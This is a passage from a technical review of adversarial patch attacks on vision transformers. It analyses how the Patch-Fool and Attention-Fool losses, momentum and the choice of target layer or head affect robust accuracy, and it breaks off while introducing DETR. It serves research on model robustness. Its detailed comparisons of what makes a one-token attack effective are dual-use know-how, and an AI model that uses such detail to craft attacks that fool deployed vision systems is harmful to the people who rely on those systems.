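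The number of pixels changed and the strength of the change probably have similar effects because the model multiplies the pixel values by a fixed matrix, so increasing either lets an attacker push the token further in any direction. The softmax makes attention respond very unevenly to this push. Halving a key's lead from 5 to 2.5 cuts its share of a query's attention from 43% to about 6%. In the simplified layer of Lovisotto and colleagues, the lead grows in proportion to the push. On that basis, halving the permitted change can remove most of the captured attention, and hijacking would begin only when the changes are strong and cover many pixels.

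The two tables fit this account but don't prove it. Fu and colleagues didn't measure attention weights at the different strengths. The accuracy of DeiT-S also declines steadily, without a sudden break, but this is only weak evidence against the account, since each image could have its own threshold and the average would still be smooth. A stronger objection is that much of the reversal comes from ResNet-50. Removing the 64/255 limit lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only 5 points, while DeiT-S loses 24.5. If one square can do only limited damage to ResNet-50, the order would flip even without any special event inside the transformer.

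The reversal is also less clear in the larger models. With 0.40% of the image changed, all in one square, DeiT-B classifies 32.13% of images correctly and ResNet-152 25.12%. When the attacker may change the whole square, attacking with cross-entropy alone reduces accuracy to 22.12% for DeiT-B and 22.64% for ResNet-152, practically a tie.

Fu and colleagues also kept the number of changed pixels at 0.5% of the image, or about 250, and let the attacker spread them over more squares:

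| Squares available | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.89% | 24.00% |
| 4 | 3.61% | 6.93% |
| 16 | 1.44% | 1.24% |
| 64 | 2.64% | 0.16% |
| All 196 | 3.57% | 0.16% |

Patch-Fool concludes that vision transformers are more vulnerable when changes are dense. That is true compared with ResNet-50, but attacks on DeiT-S still work better with 250 pixels spread over 16 squares than with 250 in one. Capturing attention with a single token is therefore not the most efficient use of those pixels. The comparison somewhat favors the 16 squares, because they let the attacker choose the best 250 pixels out of 4,096.

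Small differences in this table deserve little weight because the search misses many attacks that exist. An attacker who may use all 196 squares could always change only 16 of them, so a perfect search would never leave a higher accuracy with 196 squares than with 16. Yet DeiT-S is about two points more accurate with 196 squares than with 16. With only 0.05% of the pixels changed, ResNet-50 is 10.7 points more accurate with all squares available than with 32.

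### Models trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training shows a model attacked images during training, with their correct labels. Fu and colleagues used a fast version of this method on DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18. The training attacks changed the whole image by at most 4/255 per colour value, so the models never saw a square full of arbitrary colours. It helped against Patch-Fool all the same:

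| Model | No attack | PGD on the whole image, 2/255 | Patch-Fool, one square | Patch-Fool, two squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti, standard | 72.02% | 0.08% | 4.01% | 0.12% |
| DeiT-Ti, adversarially trained | 66.35% | 41.83% | 22.48% | 6.25% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 71.78% | 0.00% | 12.66% | 2.60% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 60.13% | 37.18% | 23.48% | 11.58% |

DeiT-Ti's accuracy rises by about 42 points against PGD and 18 points against an attack on one square. Training against a weaker attack of 2/255 already gives it 19.75% accuracy against the one-square attack, so doubling the training strength to 4/255 adds less than three points.

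Fu and colleagues stress that DeiT-Ti remains more vulnerable than ResNet-18 after this training. For one square, the difference is one percentage point, down from almost nine, and a gap that small could be chance with 2,500 images. The evidence for their claim comes from larger attacks. DeiT-Ti's accuracy is 6.25% against ResNet-18's 11.58% for two squares, and 0.72% against 2.69% for four. They didn't examine attention in the trained models. The training may have made keys harder to move, or made the values that the attacked square passes on less harmful.

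## Attention-Fool: acting on the dot products before the softmax

Patch-Fool's attention term lowers the robust accuracy of DeiT-B by only about three points. Captured attention may do little harm by itself, or the term may be a poor way to capture it. Lovisotto and colleagues argue for the second explanation, because the softmax passes back too little gradient for an attacker to learn how to redirect attention. Their attack, Attention-Fool, therefore tries to increase the logits that go into the softmax instead of the weights that come out. This helps a lot on some models and hardly at all on others, and adding momentum to the optimizer often helps more than switching to the logits.

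### Two routes through an attention head

A change to the attacked token can reach a head's output through the token's value or, by way of its key, through the attention weights. If X holds all the tokens, A(X) the attention weights and W_V the value matrix, the head computes A(X) X W_V. The product rule splits the gradient of this expression into a part that holds the weights fixed and a part that tracks how they change. Lovisotto and colleagues divided the size of the second part by the size of the first and took the median over tokens and heads, averaged over 100 ImageNet images:

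| Layer | ViT-T | ViT-B | DeiT-T | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 (range) | 0.031–0.079 | 0.033–0.080 | 0.035–0.070 | 0.039–0.057 |
| 9 | 0.171 | 0.064 | 0.076 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.061 | 0.082 | 0.083 |
| 11 | 0.428 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.192 |
| 12 | 0.442 | 0.249 | 0.212 | 0.104 |

In the first eight layers, the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. PGD uses only the sign of the total gradient, which the larger contribution almost always determines. Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that an attacker who raises only the cross-entropy loss treats the attention weights as practically constant and looks for harmful values.

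The measurement supports a bias towards values, but it doesn't show that such an attack leaves attention unchanged, because it describes only the typical token and head on a clean image. A few heads with a much higher ratio may be enough for a hijack, and the ratio may change once the patch starts to attract attention.

Lovisotto and colleagues also connect low ratios with robustness, because the DeiT models tend to have lower ratios than the ViT models and resist the attack better. This connection holds for the tiny models but is doubtful for the base models, since the ratio averaged over all 12 layers is 0.073 for ViT-B and 0.066 for DeiT-B, and DeiT-B has the higher ratio in layers 10 and 11.

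### What the softmax does to the gradient

When a logit rises slightly, its attention weight a rises at the rate a(1 − a). This rate peaks at 0.25, when the key has half of the query's attention. It is about 0.005 when attention is spread equally over 197 tokens, and 0.0099 at a = 0.99. Raising a logit by 0.1 adds about 0.025 to a weight of one half, but only about 0.0005 to a weight of 1/197. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) describes the extreme case, where one weight dominates and the rest approach zero, as a problem for training because the gradient vanishes for all tokens.

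The small derivative doesn't fully explain why cross-entropy favours the value route, however. Suppose a small pixel change alters the attacked token's value by dv and its logit for query i by dB. From the definition of attention, the output for any query other than the token's own changes by

do_i = A_ip · dv + A_ip · (v_p − o_i) · dB,

where p is the attacked token. Both terms contain the factor A_ip, so a low attention weight weakens both routes equally. The routes differ once the token has captured the query. The output o_i is then almost equal to v_p, so the second term disappears while the first is at full strength. Before that point, their relative size depends on how much v_p differs from the head's current output and on how strongly the logit responds to the pixels.

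The softmax derivative matters more for Patch-Fool's attention term, which rewards A_ip itself and so gets no gradient through the values in the layer where it applies. Its gradient is largest for queries that already give the token a middling share of their attention. The same small rise in a logit increases the reward about 50 times as much at a weight of one half as at 1/197, and hardly at all if another key's logit is 15 units higher. A reward on the logits treats all queries alike, so it gives the attacker a gradient even for queries that currently give the patch almost no attention, but it also keeps pushing on queries that already attend mostly to the patch.

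Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, offer separate evidence that the attention softmax weakens attacks. They attribute this to rounding. In single precision, a key whose logit is roughly 100 below the highest gets a weight of exactly zero, and its gradient is lost. They attacked whole images with 100 steps of PGD on a ViT-B adversarially trained on CIFAR10, and its robust accuracy was 61.10%. Multiplying the logits in every attention layer by 0.01 lowered it to 59.43%, and choosing a separate factor for each layer lowered it to 58.01%.

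A three-point gain suggests that the softmax hides some useful gradient, but not much in this model. Multiplying the logits by 0.0001 should make attention almost uniform, yet it lowered clean accuracy by only about one point, so the model may depend little on where it attends. The results also don't match those of Lovisotto and colleagues layer by layer. In an ordinary ViT-B, Jain and Dutta's histograms of the gap between the two highest logits extend to about 40 in the first layer and about 1,000 in the last. If these gaps were the main thing weakening the attention route, it should be weakest in the last layers, where Lovisotto and colleagues generally found it strongest.

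### The loss

The Attention-Fool loss takes every query-key product that involves the attacked key, in every head and layer, and reduces them to one number:

1. In each head, the attacker divides all queries by their average length, and all keys by theirs. Queries and keys then have an average length of 1. This happens only inside the loss, and the model itself still computes attention as before.
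2. The attacker computes the logits B̄ from these rescaled vectors and averages the attacked key's logit over all n queries:

   L^(l,h) = (1/n) Σ_i B̄_ip^(l,h).

3. A smooth maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, combines the heads of each layer and then the layers. The two steps collapse into one:

   L_kq = ln Σ_l Σ_h exp(L^(l,h)).

4. The attacker adds L_kq to the cross-entropy loss and maximizes the sum with PGD.

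A second version, L_kq*, replaces the average in step 2 with the logit of only the class token's query. The class token's attention has the most direct influence on the label.

Lovisotto and colleagues chose the smooth maximum so that the attacker could concentrate on the most vulnerable heads instead of making small changes in all of them. The normalization probably limits this effect severely. In a head with 64-dimensional queries and keys, a query and a key of average length have a logit between −1/8 and 1/8. Two heads at opposite ends of that range differ by 0.25, so the smooth maximum gives one only e^0.25 ≈ 1.28 times the weight of the other. Unless the attacked key becomes much longer than the average key, the smooth maximum is close to a plain average.

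The ablation fits this calculation. With momentum and the all-query loss, ViT-B's robust accuracy is 0.1% whether the attacker uses the smooth maximum or a plain average over heads and layers. For DeiT-B, the plain average is slightly stronger, reducing robust accuracy to 17.5%, compared with 19.3% for the smooth maximum. A hard maximum, which uses only the head with the highest loss at each step, is a much weaker attack, leaving robust accuracy at 45.5% for ViT-B and 58.5% for DeiT-B.

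### Why the loss fails without normalization

Without step 1, the attack barely works on ViT-B. The all-query loss lowers accuracy only from 85.0% on clean images to 81.6%, compared with 0.1% when step 1 is included. Using cross-entropy alone with the same optimizer is much more effective than omitting step 1, lowering accuracy to 3.1%. The attack without step 1 also fails on most images for DeiT-B, which still classifies 78.3% correctly.

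Lovisotto and colleagues attribute this to differences in logit scale between heads, which the exponentials in the smooth maximum amplify. If one head has an average logit of 50 and another has an average of 5, nearly all of the reward comes from the first, whether or not it's a useful head to capture.

This is probably only part of the explanation. The hard maximum also restricts the reward to one head at a time, yet with normalization it still reduces ViT-B's accuracy to 45.5%. The balance between the attention and classification losses may explain the rest. With normalization, L_kq can change by only about a quarter of a unit for keys of ordinary length, while the cross-entropy loss can rise by several units. Without normalization, the attention term can grow by tens of units, and the attacker may use all 768 pixel values to increase attention rather than to produce the wrong label. Patch-Fool's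 plain sum may have failed on DeiT-B for the same reason. Multiplying the unnormalized attention loss by a small constant would separate the two explanations, but Lovisotto and colleagues don't report this test.

### How much the attention term adds

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet images, each with one 16×16-pixel patch in the top left corner. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. Models marked 384 take larger images, and the patch covers only 0.17% of each.

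| Attack | ViT-T | ViT-B | ViT-B-384 | DeiT-T | DeiT-B | DeiT-B-384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 85.0 | 86.4 | 69.4 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 13.5 | 31.2 | 19.8 | 36.0 | 58.8 |
| + all-query loss | 0.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 13.1 | 35.5 | 55.1 |
| + class-token loss | 0.3 | 2.6 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 33.7 | 57.2 |
| Cross-entropy with momentum | 0.0 | 3.1 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 16.8 | 41.7 |
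| + all-query loss | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 39.8 |
| + class-token loss | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 40.6 |
| Patch-Fool loss with momentum | 0.3 | 17.5 | 47.8 | 3.2 | 52.9 | 68.2 |

On ViT-B, adding momentum to plain PGD lowers robust accuracy from 13.5% to 3.1%, adding the class-token loss lowers it to 2.6%, and adding both lowers it to 0.1%. The two improvements largely overlap, so the class-token loss lowers accuracy by 10.9 points when added to plain PGD but by only 3 points when added to PGD with momentum.

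The gain is clearest on ViT-B-384, where momentum leaves 13.2% of the images correctly classified and the class-token loss cuts this to 1.9%.

On the DeiT models, momentum matters far more than the class-token loss. For DeiT-B, momentum lowers robust accuracy by 19.2 points, from 36.0% to 16.8%, and the class-token loss lowers it by another 3.7. For DeiT-B-384, the class-token loss adds 1.1 points, or 11 images out of 1,000, which could easily be chance.

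The all-query loss weakens the attack on DeiT-B, leaving robust accuracy at 19.3% instead of 16.8%. That difference of 25 images would not mean much alone, but the gap was larger when Lovisotto and colleagues moved the patch to the centre of the image. Robust accuracy was then 20.9% under cross-entropy with momentum, 28.5% under the all-query loss and 11.7% under the class-token loss. Rewarding all 197 queries equally probably gives up some damage to the class token in exchange for attention from tokens that affect the answer only indirectly. The class-token loss can also weaken the attack, as it did on DeiT-B-384 with a central patch, where it raised robust accuracy from 42.3% to 45.9%.

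These results seem to conflict with the claim that ordinary attacks mostly overlook the weakness in attention. Momentum averages the same cross-entropy gradients that those attacks use, yet it still brings ViT-B down to 3.1%. The value part of the gradient may jump back and forth and cancel in the average, while the weaker attention part keeps pointing the same way. It is equally possible that harmful values alone are enough for most images. Lovisotto and colleagues mention that some attacks succeed with only minor changes in the last layer's attention. They show attention maps for only a handful of examples, in heads they picked because attention had changed a lot there. Choosing between the two explanations would require averages over many images, for attacks with and without the attention term.

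The attack depends heavily on controlling the whole square. Lovisotto and colleagues shrank the patch within its square and repeated the attack with the class-token loss:

| Patch size in pixels | Share of the square | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 100% | 0.1% | 13.1% |
| 14×14 | 77% | 1.9% | 24.2% |
| 12×12 | 56% | 6.3% | 39.2% |
| 10×10 | 39% | 22.3% | 52.8% |
| 8×8 | 25% | 50.1% | 65.3% |

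DeiT-B gets three times as many images right when the patch covers just over half of the square. Sparse Patch-Fool's results on DeiT-S depended similarly on how much of the square was changed, although in that attack the attacker could choose which pixels to change.

### Forcing a particular wrong answer

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one specific wrong label. Lovisotto and colleagues chose the first of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the target for every image and counted how often the patch turned a correct answer into that class. Higher numbers now mean a stronger attack. With momentum, the success rates in percent were:

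| Objective | ViT-T | ViT-B | ViT-B-384 | DeiT-T | DeiT-B | DeiT-B-384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100.0 | 42.7 | 23.8 | 100.0 | 75.2 | 4.7 |
| + all-query loss | 100.0 | 43.1 | 21.1 | 99.1 | 74.6 | 4.6 |
| + class-token loss | 100.0 | 43.6 | 22.4 | 98.4 | 77.1 | 4.0 |

The attention losses raise the success rate in three cases, by at most 1.9 points, and lower it in seven. Without momentum, they cut the success rate on ViT-B from 30.0% to about 20%.

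Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that targeted attacks need a different balance between the two losses. An untargeted attacker can increase the cross-entropy loss without limit, while a targeted attacker reduces it towards zero. They also warn that the target class may be unusually easy or hard for some models.

The mechanism suggests another reason. Drawing attention away from the object removes evidence for the true class, which helps an attacker who will accept any mistake, but it doesn't determine which wrong class the model predicts. That has to come from the value that the attacked token passes on, and the attention losses don't reward a particular value. ViT-B is also much easier than DeiT-B to push into an error of any kind, yet an attacker can force a chosen class far more often on DeiT-B.

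### Is it a better loss than Patch-Fool's?

Lovisotto and colleagues say that rewarding weights after the softmax is a mistake, and they take the poor results of the Patch-Fool loss in the main table as confirmation. To compare only the losses, they fixed Patch-Fool's square in the corner instead of choosing it by attention, and they replaced the Adam optimizer with PGD and momentum.

Lovisotto and colleagues don't say whether they kept the correction for conflicting gradients, which Fu and colleagues treat as part of Patch-Fool. In Fu and colleagues' own ablation on DeiT-B, Patch-Fool without the correction did far worse than cross-entropy alone. Lovisotto and colleagues' results show the same pattern. The Patch-Fool loss does worse than cross-entropy with momentum on all six models, and on DeiT-B it leaves 52.9% accuracy instead of 16.8%. An attention term that works as intended should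 not triple the accuracy that remains after the attack.

The missing correction is the most likely explanation, but Fu and colleagues also tuned their weight of 0.002 for Adam, and it may not suit PGD, which keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Either way, the test doesn't isolate the choice between attention logits and attention weights, because each loss also needs a way to keep attention from overwhelming classification. Attention-Fool had its normalization in this comparison, and without it would have done worse than the Patch-Fool loss on both ViT-B and DeiT-B.

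On DeiT-B, the two attacks improve on their own cross-entropy baselines by similar amounts, 3.2 points for the full Patch-Fool objective and 3.7 for the class-token version of Attention-Fool. The experiments differ in their images, optimizers and choice of square, so the results can't be used to rank the losses, but they don't suggest that either has a large advantage.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, tested both losses on models that assign a class to every pixel of an image. Their formula for Patch-Fool includes the correction, while their formula for Attention-Fool lacks the normalization. The patch measured 150×150 pixels, about 88 times the area of a 16×16 square, and the attacker wanted a particular false labelling. One kind of target, "Permute", swapped each class in the picture for one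 that wasn't there, and the other, "Strip", consisted of stripes of random classes. The score is the overlap between the model's output and the attacker's target, so higher means a stronger attack:

| Model and target | PGD | Patch-Fool | Attention-Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer, Permute | 54.73% | 57.21% | 55.19% |
| SegFormer, Strip | 47.80% | 46.55% | 45.91% |
| UPerNet with DeiT, Permute | 81.64% | 82.41% | 80.93% |
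| UPerNet with DeiT, Strip | 88.26% | 87.29% | 88.65% |
| SeMask with Swin, Permute | 30.58% | 31.73% | 29.62% |
| SeMask with Swin, Strip | 30.47% | 30.48% | 28.08% |

Patch-Fool beats Attention-Fool in five of six cases, but this time Attention-Fool is the loss used without its safeguard. Both stay within 2.5 points of PGD, which has no attention term. Yuan and colleagues also gave PGD a different step setting, so small differences from it may have nothing to do with attention. The comparison uses a large patch and a targeted goal, so it is weak evidence about one-token attacks on classifiers. It still counts against the idea that rewarding weights after the softmax cannot work.

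Another of their attacks supports the suspicion about the missing correction. They modified DAG, a segmentation attack, to also reward attention to the patch, measured after the softmax, without correcting for conflicting gradients. This weakened DAG in five of six cases, by as much as 11 points on the model with a DeiT backbone.

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of Attention-Fool on newer image backbones, and no rerun of the original comparison with both safeguards in place. Later papers attack attention in other ways. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) targets both the attention of large pretrained vision models and their embeddings, the vectors that other systems use as input, so the overall damage doesn't show how much attacking attention contributes. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) includes an attention term in an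 attack on robot policies, with a patch of 50×50 pixels. For a single 16×16 square on an image classifier, the main evidence is still the 2022 figures for ViT and DeiT, where the gain over a well-optimized ordinary attack ranges from 11 points on ViT-B-384 to about one on DeiT-B-384.

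## Aiming the attack at one layer or one head

The Attention-Fool loss rewards attention to the patch in every head of every layer, because Lovisotto and colleagues could not tell in advance which head or layer would be the weakest. They also tried rewarding attention in one layer at a time, and the results varied greatly by layer. Targeting layer 1 of ViT-B reduces its accuracy to 0%, while targeting layer 2 reduces it only to 39.1%.

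### One layer at a time

In each run, the attacker keeps the cross-entropy loss and adds the all-query attention loss for a single layer, still combining that layer's heads with the smooth maximum. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with cross-entropy alone for comparison:

| Layers in the attention term | ViT-T | ViT-B | DeiT-T | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy alone) | 0.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 16.8 |
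| All | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 19.3 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 36.3 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 39.1 | 2.2 | 56.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 1.0 | 43.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 0.8 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 1.3 | 23.9 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 23.9 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 18.4 |
| 9 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 21.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 23.5 |
| 11 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 23.1 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 25.4 |

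Lovisotto and colleagues compare the single layers only with the all-layer loss and don't list the settings for this test. The all-layer row matches their main experiment with momentum on all four models, so the first row of the table, which also uses momentum, is almost certainly the right baseline. The choice matters because cross-entropy without momentum leaves 36.0% on DeiT-B, and compared with that figure, nine of the twelve layers would seem to improve the attack.

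On DeiT-B, adding an attention term aimed at any single layer weakens the attack compared with the proper baseline, cross-entropy alone. Aiming at layer 8 leaves 16 more images out of 1,000 correctly classified, which could be chance, but aiming at layer 2 leaves 393 more. On ViT-B, aiming at layer 1 or any of layers 9 to 12 strengthens the attack, layer 8 makes no difference, and layers 2 to 7 weaken it.

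The tiny models misclassify nearly every attacked image for almost any choice of target layer. This is little evidence about the role of attention, because attacking with cross-entropy alone already reduces their accuracy to 0.0% and 1.5%. The only clear effect is that targeting too early a layer weakens the attack. With layer 1 as the target, accuracy is 7.5% on ViT-T and 14.0% on DeiT-T.

Lovisotto and colleagues find no pattern across the models that would tell an attacker which layer to pick. This holds for the best layer, but the worst is layer 1 or 2 in all four models, and later layers are much safer choices for the attacker. Targeting layer 9 comes within two points of the all-layer attack on every model, although this is clear only after seeing the results.

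### What changes with depth

Part of the attack's drop in strength may come from aiming at fewer heads, whatever their depth. The gradient of the smooth maximum is a weighted average of the heads' gradients. ViT-B has 144 heads, so each gets a weight of roughly 1/144 in the all-layer loss and 1/12 when the attacker aims at one layer. The gradients from 144 heads probably cancel to a large extent, and those from 12 heads less so. If so, the single-layer loss has a larger gradient with respect to the pixels, which leaves the cross-entropy loss with less influence on the perturbation. This is conjecture, since the paper gives no gradient lengths for these runs. It also can't explain on its own why aiming at layer 2 works so much worse than aiming at layer 9, because both layers have 12 heads.

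Another candidate is the ratio of the gradient through the attention weights to the gradient through the values, which grows in the last layers. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the same growth in two small models, from about 0.03 in the middle layers to 0.469 in layer 12 for ViT-S and 0.198 for DeiT-S.

The growth in the ratio does not explain the good results in ViT-B's last layers well. Between layers 3 and 8, the ratio hardly changes, while robust accuracy drops from 21.4% to 3.2%. Between layers 9 and 12, the ratio roughly quadruples, but robust accuracy stays near 1%. Layer 2, the worst target, has the third-highest ratio. Across the twelve layers, the rank correlation between the ratio and robust accuracy is about −0.5 for ViT-B, which could easily be chance with so few layers, and practically zero for DeiT-B.

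It isn't clear whether a higher ratio should make an extra reward for shifting attention more or less useful. Where the gradient through the attention weights is relatively large, cross-entropy alone already gives the attacker some guidance on how to shift attention. The extra reward should then help most in the early layers, where that guidance is weakest, but it usually does harm there.

The singular values of the query and key matrices are no better at predicting which layer to target. They are largest in layer 1 of both base models, but targeting that layer is the best choice on ViT-B and one of the worst on DeiT-B. They fall from layer 2 to layer 6 in both models, which should make attention harder to capture, but the attack gets stronger across those layers.

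A difference that follows directly from the architecture may be more important. For one head, the average logit in the loss can be written as

L^(l,h) = q̄ · k_p / √d,

where q̄ is the mean of the rescaled queries and k_p the rescaled key of the attacked token. In layer 1, the other tokens have not yet received anything from the patch, so their queries are the same as in the clean image. The attacker can raise the logit only by moving the key towards a nearly fixed point. (The attacked token's own query also changes, but it is one of 197.) From layer 2 onwards, the patch can move the queries as well, through the information it passed on in earlier layers, and it has more opportunities to do so the deeper the target lies.

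The attacker can therefore increase a late-layer reward in more ways, and some of them involve changing other tokens in ways that may also push the model towards an error. An early-layer reward requires one particular kind of key, and producing that key may use up pixel changes that the attacker needs for a harmful value. This would explain the broad trend, but it is untested because Lovisotto and colleagues don't report how much of the change in the logits came from the keys and how much from the queries.

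One might also expect the opposite trend, since a change in layer 1 has eleven more layers to spread through. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) offers some support for this spreading. It counts the neurons most responsible for adversarial effects in each layer of a vision transformer. The first three layers contain few of them, but their share reaches 30 to 40% in the fourth to ninth layers under the looser definitions. The feed-forward networks also appeared more susceptible than the attention blocks, so early damage may spread without captured attention.

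Layer 1 gives an attack the most room to spread, but it is among the best targets only in ViT-B. In the other three models, it is the worst or third-worst choice, perhaps because the residual connections preserve the object's own tokens after an early capture, so later layers can still use them. The ViT-B exception is unexplained.

### The last layer

The classifier reads only the class token, so what the 196 image tokens attend to in the final layer, layer 12, doesn't affect the prediction. But their queries carry 196/197 of the weight in the all-query loss. Aiming that loss at layer 12 therefore mostly rewards attention that has no effect, although a key that attracts the image tokens' queries will often attract the class token's query too. The attack still works on ViT-B, where it leaves 1.0% of the images correctly classified, but on DeiT-B layer 12 is the least effective target apart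 from the first three layers.

A loss that rewards only the class token's attention would suit this layer much better. Lovisotto and colleagues didn't test this loss on individual layers, but when they applied it across all layers, it was the only attention loss that clearly improved the attack on DeiT-B.

Some of the attacks by Lovisotto and colleagues succeeded with only minor changes in the last layer's attention. In such cases, the patch may have captured attention in an earlier layer, or it may have worked mainly through its value vector. These possibilities can't be distinguished from a map of the last layer, so an undisturbed map doesn't rule out hijacking. A dramatic map for the image tokens' queries in layer 12 isn't evidence of hijacking either, because the classifier never uses that attention.

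### Choosing the square by layer

In Patch-Fool, the choice of layer affects which square is attacked, because the attack picks the square that receives the most attention in the clean image. Fu and colleagues compared the layers on DeiT-B. Squares chosen using attention from layers 1 to 6 left between 21.0% and 24.0% of the images correctly classified, compared with between 27.5% and 28.1% for layers 7 to 12.

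A random square leaves 24.76% accuracy, so choosing the square from early layers helps the attacker a little, while choosing it from late layers is slightly worse than random. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the mixing of tokens, citing attention maps that show more complex relations between squares after layer 6. Mixing could explain why the late layers are no use for deciding where to put a patch, but then the results should be close to random, not about three points worse.

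The jump of almost six points between layers 6 and 7 is probably real, but the differences among the early layers are less reliable. Fu and colleagues report 21.03% for layer 5 in this test and 22.12% in their comparison of selection rules, apparently with the same settings, so a one-point gap can arise without any change in the method. Layer 1 or 6 would have worked about as well as their default, layer 5.

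Late layers can be poor for choosing which square to perturb but still be good targets for the reward, as they are on ViT-B. The selection rule uses attention on a clean image, where the most-attended token may draw attention because of content from elsewhere in the image. The reward is applied to an image that already contains the patch, and the residual connections carry the patch's own content up to the last layer.

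### Spreading the pressure over heads

Lovisotto and colleagues define the loss for a single head but never report an attack on one fixed head. The nearest they come is a test of nine ways to combine heads and layers. Under the hard maximum, the attacker pursues only the currently most affected head, which can change from step to step. Robust accuracies for the base models, all with momentum, were:

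| Over layers | Over heads | ViT-B | ViT-B-384 | DeiT-B | DeiT-B-384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth maximum | Smooth maximum | 0.1 | 2.5 | 19.3 | 39.8 |
| Smooth maximum | Average | 0.2 | 2.7 | 17.8 | 40.6 |
| Smooth maximum | Hard maximum | 3.3 | 5.8 | 36.6 | 45.9 |
| Average | Smooth maximum | 0.0 | 2.9 | 18.3 | 40.4 |
| Average | Average | 0.1 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 39.6 |
| Average | Hard maximum | 2.4 | 9.2 | 23.8 | 43.6 |
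| Hard maximum | Smooth maximum | 15.6 | 26.7 | 27.1 | 45.7 |
| Hard maximum | Average | 13.8 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 46.1 |
| Hard maximum | Hard maximum | 45.5 | 59.7 | 58.5 | 58.8 |
| No attention term | – | 3.1 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 41.7 |

Attacking all heads together is always more effective than targeting only the most affected one. On DeiT-B, switching from the smooth to the hard maximum over heads weakens the attack, raising robust accuracy from 19.3% to 36.6%. The loss is smaller on ViT-B-384, where targeting one head per layer still gives a stronger attack than cross-entropy alone. The difference nearly disappears in the tiny models, because their robust accuracy is close to zero either way and they have only three heads per layer, so targeting one leaves out just two.

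The smooth maximum can differ from a plain average more than its formula suggests for keys of ordinary length. When only the top head in each layer counts, averaging over layers leaves DeiT-B with 23.8% accuracy, while the smooth maximum leaves it with 36.6%. This gap of 128 images suggests that some layers' losses grow large enough to dominate the smooth maximum, perhaps because the attacked key becomes much longer than the rest.

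The table does not rule out an effective attack on a single head, because a well-chosen fixed head might do far better than the hard maximum over heads. In the single-layer runs, most fixed layers beat the hard maximum. On ViT-B, targeting whichever layer has the highest loss leaves 15.6% of the images correctly classified, and eight of the twelve fixed layers give stronger attacks. On DeiT-B, nine of the twelve do. The highest loss occurs where the attacked key already lies closest to the queries, which need not be where captured attention does the most damage.

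DeiT-B stands out in both tests because none of the 21 versions of the all-query loss (nine ways of combining heads and layers, plus twelve single layers) beats cross-entropy with momentum. The attention term's weakness on this model is therefore unlikely to come from a poor choice of layers or heads.

### What later work adds on heads

A search of later papers found no per-head success rates for a one-token attack. The closest method is in *Attention Hijacking* by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), though they attack vision-language models with faint changes to the whole image. They aim to make the model give one fixed response to any question accompanying the image. Their attack rewards the language model's attention to image tokens, and they varied which layers and heads the reward covers.

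Rewarding attention in all layers worked best on questions the attacker had not optimized for, and restricting the reward to later layers weakened the attack. A moderate fraction of the heads was enough, so Wang and colleagues used 40%, chosen at random across all layers. Since a random selection works, the attack probably doesn't depend on a few special heads. However, an ordinary attack without this reward noticeably shifted attention in only some heads of the middle layers. Attention-Fool also typically worked best when it targeted all layers, but its results on ViT-B don't match the weakness of later layers found here. The two attacks differ too much for the results of one to confirm or refute those of the other.

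Studies of ordinary images show that heads in a vision transformer differ in what they do and how much they matter. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) identifies two first-layer heads as very important to a pretrained model's output, and describes another head that makes every square attend to the one above it. It also finds that the importance of heads in higher layers depends more on the image, so the best head to attack could differ from image to image, at least in the deeper layers. A head that attends by position might also be hard to hijack, because the attacker can't change the position vectors. But the study didn't test attacks, and a head that is important on clean images isn't necessarily vulnerable.

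*Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (2025) comes closer to a suitable experiment. It examines individual heads in models fine-tuned on images with irrelevant elements such as axis labels and colour bars, and describes disabling single heads to see how performance changes. For a one-token attack, researchers could restore the clean attention weights in one head at a time and count how many images return to the correct label. This would measure each head's contribution directly, without relying on the optimizer to find the best attack on that head.

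## Replacing the attacked token in the detector DETR

To test whether attention to a patch causes the error, researchers can undo one part of the attack inside the network and see whether the model recovers. This is a better test than a map of tokens attending to the patch, which doesn't prove causation. Lovisotto and colleagues ran it on the object detector DETR, restoring only the token that the attacker had targeted and leaving the patch's other effects in place. Detection recovered almost fully when the attacker had rewarded attention to that token, but hardly at all when the attacker had used only the standard loss.

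### How DETR gets from an image to boxes

Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) introduced DETR in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. Its ResNet produces a grid of features with 1/32 of the image's height and width, so an 800×800-pixel image gives 25 × 25 = 625 cells, each of them a token. The tokens pass through an encoder with six attention layers, in which every token can attend to every other.

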